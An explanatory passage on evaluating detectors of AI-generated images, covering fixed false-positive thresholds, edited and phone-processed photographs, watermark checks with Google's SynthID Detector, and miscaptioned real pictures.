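AUC combines results from all thresholds, including many that no art market or platform would use. Detectors with the same AUC can therefore perform very differently at the thresholds that matter in practice, as in these three hypothetical examples, all with an AUC of 0.90. The last column assumes a base rate of 1%.

| Detector | Recall at 1% false positives | Share of flags that are right |
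|---|---|---|
| Scores 80% of the generated images above every real one, and can't tell the rest from real images | 80% | 45% |
| Scores follow two bell curves of equal width | 30% | 23% |
| Scores 80% of the real images below every generated one, and can't tell the rest from generated images | 5% | 5% |

The detector in the bottom row would be nearly useless to a platform. A real detector could perform similarly if it classified most photographs correctly but mistook one common type, such as pictures from a particular phone, for generated images.

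Some recent evaluations therefore report recall at a fixed false positive rate. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a rate of 1%, because false positives are harmful in content moderation and a detector with a high AUC may catch very little at a strict threshold. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) sets limits such as 5% and raises the threshold of any detector that exceeds them. It doesn't lower the threshold of a detector already below the limit, so that detector's recall at the limit may be higher than the reported figure.

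Evaluators usually use the test images to find the threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate, and that threshold can differ for other photographs. An operator should therefore measure the false positive rate on a recent sample of its own photographs, at the threshold it plans to use.

The sample of real photographs used to measure the false positive rate has to be fairly large. If the true rate is 1%, a test on 1,000 real photographs will produce about 10 false alarms, give or take 3. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 systems, including five commercial services, and found that some ranked images well but performed much worse at their default threshold of 0.5. The test had 79 fakes and only 21 real images, so a single false alarm changes a system's false positive rate by almost 5 percentage points. A system with a true rate of 10% would still have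 about a one in nine chance of producing no false alarms on that test.

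## Edited photographs, phone cameras and other mixed cases

The tests described so far treat every image as either human-made or AI-generated, but many pictures are a mixture. In November 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph taken while he was watching football with his father. OpenAI's verification tool found in it the hidden watermark that the company's image tools add. Khanna replied that AI had only blurred some family pictures for privacy, and posted the original with those pictures blocked out. That version had no watermark, and a commercial detector from Hive rated it unlikely to contain AI-generated content, according to Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026).

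Whether the first version counts as AI-generated depends on the definition. People use the term, or the word "fake", in at least three senses:

- A model invented what the picture shows.
- A model produced some of the pixels.
- The picture misleads people about what happened.

If Khanna's account is right, the photograph fits only the definition about pixels. Other mixed cases divide the definitions differently:

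| Case | Did a model invent the content? | Did a model produce the pixels? | Is it misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with one object replaced | Only the object | Some or all | If the object matters |
| Photograph enlarged by AI | Sometimes fine detail | Nearly all | Rarely |
| Photograph passed through a decoder | No | All | No |
| Human drawing finished with an AI tool | In part | Some or all | If sold as entirely handmade |
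| Generated picture, printed and photographed | Yes | None in the new file | If passed off as a real scene |
| Genuine photograph with a false caption | No | No | Yes |

A pixel classifier works best when "AI-generated" is defined by whether a model produced the pixels, and even then only if the model left a trace. It can detect invented content to the extent that such content occurs together with these traces, as it does in most test collections.

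### One replaced object

A small edit can change the meaning of a photograph. In *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact also describes altered versions of photographs posted by another MP, Lee Anderson. In one, somebody had changed the ethnicity of some supporters and rewritten their sign to mock the party's voters.

Whether a detector catches such an edit may depend on how the editing program saves it. A latent diffusion editor compresses the whole photograph into a latent, changes the part that corresponds to the object, and decodes the result. The decoder therefore produces every pixel, including those far from the object. Some programs then paste the original pixels back around the object.

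Consider a ResNet-50 detector that shrinks a 1,024 × 1,024 photograph to 224 × 224. An object 128 pixels wide shrinks to 28 pixels and fits into one of the 49 cells of the network's final 7 × 7 grid. The head works on the average over the cells, so the logit z is the average of 49 separate contributions. Suppose a cell contributes +4 if it has the decoder's trace and −4 if it doesn't:

| Photograph | Cells with the trace | z | Score |
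|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | −4.00 | 0.018 |
| Object replaced, original pixels pasted back around it | 1 | −3.84 | 0.021 |
| Object replaced, whole picture decoded | 49 | 4.00 | 0.982 |
| Nothing replaced, whole picture decoded | 49 | 4.00 | 0.982 |

This is a simplification, because each cell of a real network also responds to its surroundings, but it shows how a detector can flag an edited photograph without responding to the edit itself. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* provides some evidence that this happens. In partly repainted photographs, the encoder and decoder alone accounted for nearly all of the change in spectrum. A detector that relies on that change would lose most of its evidence if the editor pasted the original pixels back outside the repainted area.

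Scoring small crops separately and using the highest score would make a single object easier to find but would also raise more false alarms. If each of sixteen crops has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

Harmless edits can also produce high scores. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, describes a genuine video of Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café. Hive's detector gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and some social media users took this as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background slightly.

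### Decoded photographs, finished drawings and photographed prints

A photograph that has only been through a decoder shows the same scene, but a model has recalculated every pixel. Researchers disagree on whether to label it real or generated. Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained their detector to label such copies as generated. The detector then succeeded on images made from prompts, which shows that a detector can learn enough from the decoder's trace without seeing any invented content. The organisers of the NTIRE 2026 competition included compression by neural networks among their alterations. This also encodes and decodes a picture, but they kept the "real" label on real photographs compressed this way. To satisfy both labelling rules, a detector would have to tell one kind of decoder from another.

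If an artist finishes their own drawing with an AI tool that uses latent diffusion and saves the decoded picture, the decoder's trace covers the whole drawing, whether the tool changed only a hat or repainted nearly everything. A high score from a detector that relies on this trace wouldn't show how much of the work was the artist's. An art market that allows AI colouring but not AI composition would need other evidence, such as sketches or saved stages of the drawing.

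Printing a generated picture and photographing the print keeps the invented content but replaces the pixels with ones from a camera, the reverse of decoding a real picture. In the re-digitisation test by Li and colleagues, DIRE missed nearly all such pictures, while AIDE, which also uses CLIP features, lost little of its recall. Some detectors therefore seem to respond partly to what a picture shows. They may be detecting styles and compositions that are common in generated pictures but that people can also use, so the result doesn't show that they can recognise content invented by a model.

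### Zoom and night modes

AI-enlarged photographs are harder to label because the model sometimes invents content. Enlarging a picture fourfold in each direction turns every pixel into sixteen, so the software must estimate most of the new values. Its estimates depend on how it was trained. Suppose a blurred pixel is equally likely to have been 0 or 200 in the sharp original. A network trained to minimise squared error will output 100, because the average squared error is then 10,000, compared with 20,000 for either 0 or 200. The result is a grey blur. GAN-style training, which rewards pictures that look real, favours 0 or 200 instead, so the result is sharp but may be wrong.

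In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026), Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues from Samsung and the University of Toronto show how generative AI in a camera can change the content of a photograph. On an enlarged number plate, an R became an A, an M became an N, and an 8 came to look like a B. Enlarging a face changed the direction of its gaze and the shape of its mouth. A network that brightened a dark photograph made a QR code unreadable. The researchers consider most invented detail harmless because it only sharpens edges or texture.

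One proposal is for the camera to store a 180-kilobyte network inside each picture file. The network reconstructs the picture as it was before the generative step. On enlarged text, the published scores correspond to a typical error of about 7 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 11 for a network that had only the finished picture. On brightened night scenes, the errors were about 4 levels with the stored network and 18 with the other. On ordinary enlarged photographs, the stored network helped only slightly. The method needs the camera maker's cooperation, but it can show what changed, which a detector's single score can't.

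In this experiment, the "authentic" versions of the ordinary photographs were also produced by a neural network, but one trained without the GAN-like step. Masud and colleagues therefore call an image "authentic" if it has no invented content, even if a model produced its pixels. Older detector research used a different definition. In the 2019 experiment by Wang and colleagues, two of the eleven "generators" were networks that enlarged photographs and brightened dark ones. A detector was scored as correct for flagging much the same processing that phones now apply to ordinary pictures.

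### Whether phone photographs are still real

In *Deepfakes*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Janis Keuper and Margret Keuper argue that this processing undermines the usual idea of a real image. More than 90% of photographs now come from phones, which may combine several exposures and the output of several cameras. The Keupers expect the neural networks that do this processing to become more like image generators as phones get faster. If real and fake pictures both go through essentially the same algorithms, detectors that look for low-level traces will tend to fail.

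They add that developers can't easily discover this from existing tests, because the real images in them are old. Of the 15 collections they examined, eight took real images from ImageNet, created in 2009, and seven from LSUN, created in 2015. They conclude that "fake" needs a definition based on meaning, such as whether somebody altered the image with harmful intent. They admit that they can't yet suggest which alterations should be allowed, and that detection may be the wrong solution altogether.

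Their own experiments support only part of this argument. They ran six detectors on 1,000 iPhone photographs from the web and a few dozen raw files, which they took themselves with two newer iPhones. These are the shares correctly called real:

| Detector | Web photographs | iPhone 13 mini, good light | iPhone 13 mini, poor light | iPhone 15 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 99% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
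| Fusing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GRAM | 92% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| DCT | 88% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| LGRAD | 74% | 22% | 40% | 20% |
| DIRE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Phones process dark scenes more heavily, so if this processing causes false alarms, they should be more common in poor light. That was true only of DCT, which works on frequencies. CNNSpot and LGRAD did better in poor light. The phone's processing also may not have caused the striking failures on the iPhone 15 Pro. Raw files usually contain less of that processing than ordinary phone pictures and have no JPEG compression. A detector that has learned to associate JPEG marks with real photographs could flag raw files simply because they lack those marks.

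von Stryk and Keuper later offered a simpler definition, although Janis Keuper is an author of both papers. An image is real if a camera captured it from a physical scene, whatever processing the phone applied, and fake only if a generative model synthesised its content. A night-mode photograph is therefore real, and a detector that flags it has made a mistake. Their larger test did find many such mistakes, but hardly any of its photographs came from recent phones.

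This reply is convincing as a definition for ordinary phone pictures, because merging ten exposures of a street doesn't add anything that wasn't there. It is less clear about the misread number plate, where a camera captured a real car and a model made up some of the letters. It also doesn't answer the technical half of the Keupers' argument. If a phone's network and an image generator leave the same trace, deciding that the phone picture is real won't help a classifier separate the two.

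### The watermark detector and the politicians' photographs

Google's SynthID Detector, which opened to the public in October 2026, avoids that problem by looking for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao deliberately put into their tools' output. A classifier, by contrast, searches for a generator's accidental traces. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, quotes the site's warning that it "is not a general AI detector". It can miss a generated picture if another company's generator made it or if heavy editing damaged the watermark. A picture in which it finds the watermark may be wholly generated or only edited.

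Two weeks after the launch, Full Fact (2026) reported that the tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although those who posted them said they weren't. Full Fact says Google then updated the tool, which now returns "Unsure" for these images. The change suggests that the evidence for a watermark was weak, but it doesn't show how the images were made. The tool may have detected a watermark that wasn't there, which Google concedes can happen in very rare cases. Alternatively, somebody may have used an AI editing feature without the politician knowing.

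Rijo notes that Google's researchers, in a test, detected a version of the watermark made for partners 99.72% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Google hasn't published that rate for the public tool. If it were also 0.1%, the million checks people make each day across Google's products could produce up to 1,000 false positives.

Asking a chatbot to interpret the watermark can add errors. In January 2026, the White House posted a real photograph of an arrested activist, altered with AI to show her crying. The Intercept (2026) asked Google's Gemini about it three times. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI, then called the picture authentic, then said Google's AI hadn't made it. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes a picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace. Gemini said Grimace had been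 added to a real photograph, but Google's tools had generated the entire scene.

### Real pictures with false captions

Checking an image's pixels for traces of generation or a watermark cannot reveal a false caption, because the image gets the same score whether its caption is true or false. Full Fact found that a widely shared video of hundreds of stationary ships, supposedly in the Strait of Hormuz, was filmed from a plane near Chittagong airport in Bangladesh. A perfect detector would have correctly classified every frame as real.

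Most of what the charity Full Fact checks still has nothing to do with AI. Its *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content accounts for nearly a quarter of the total. Much of the rest consists of written or spoken claims. When a picture is miscaptioned, a fact-checker has to establish where and when it was taken.
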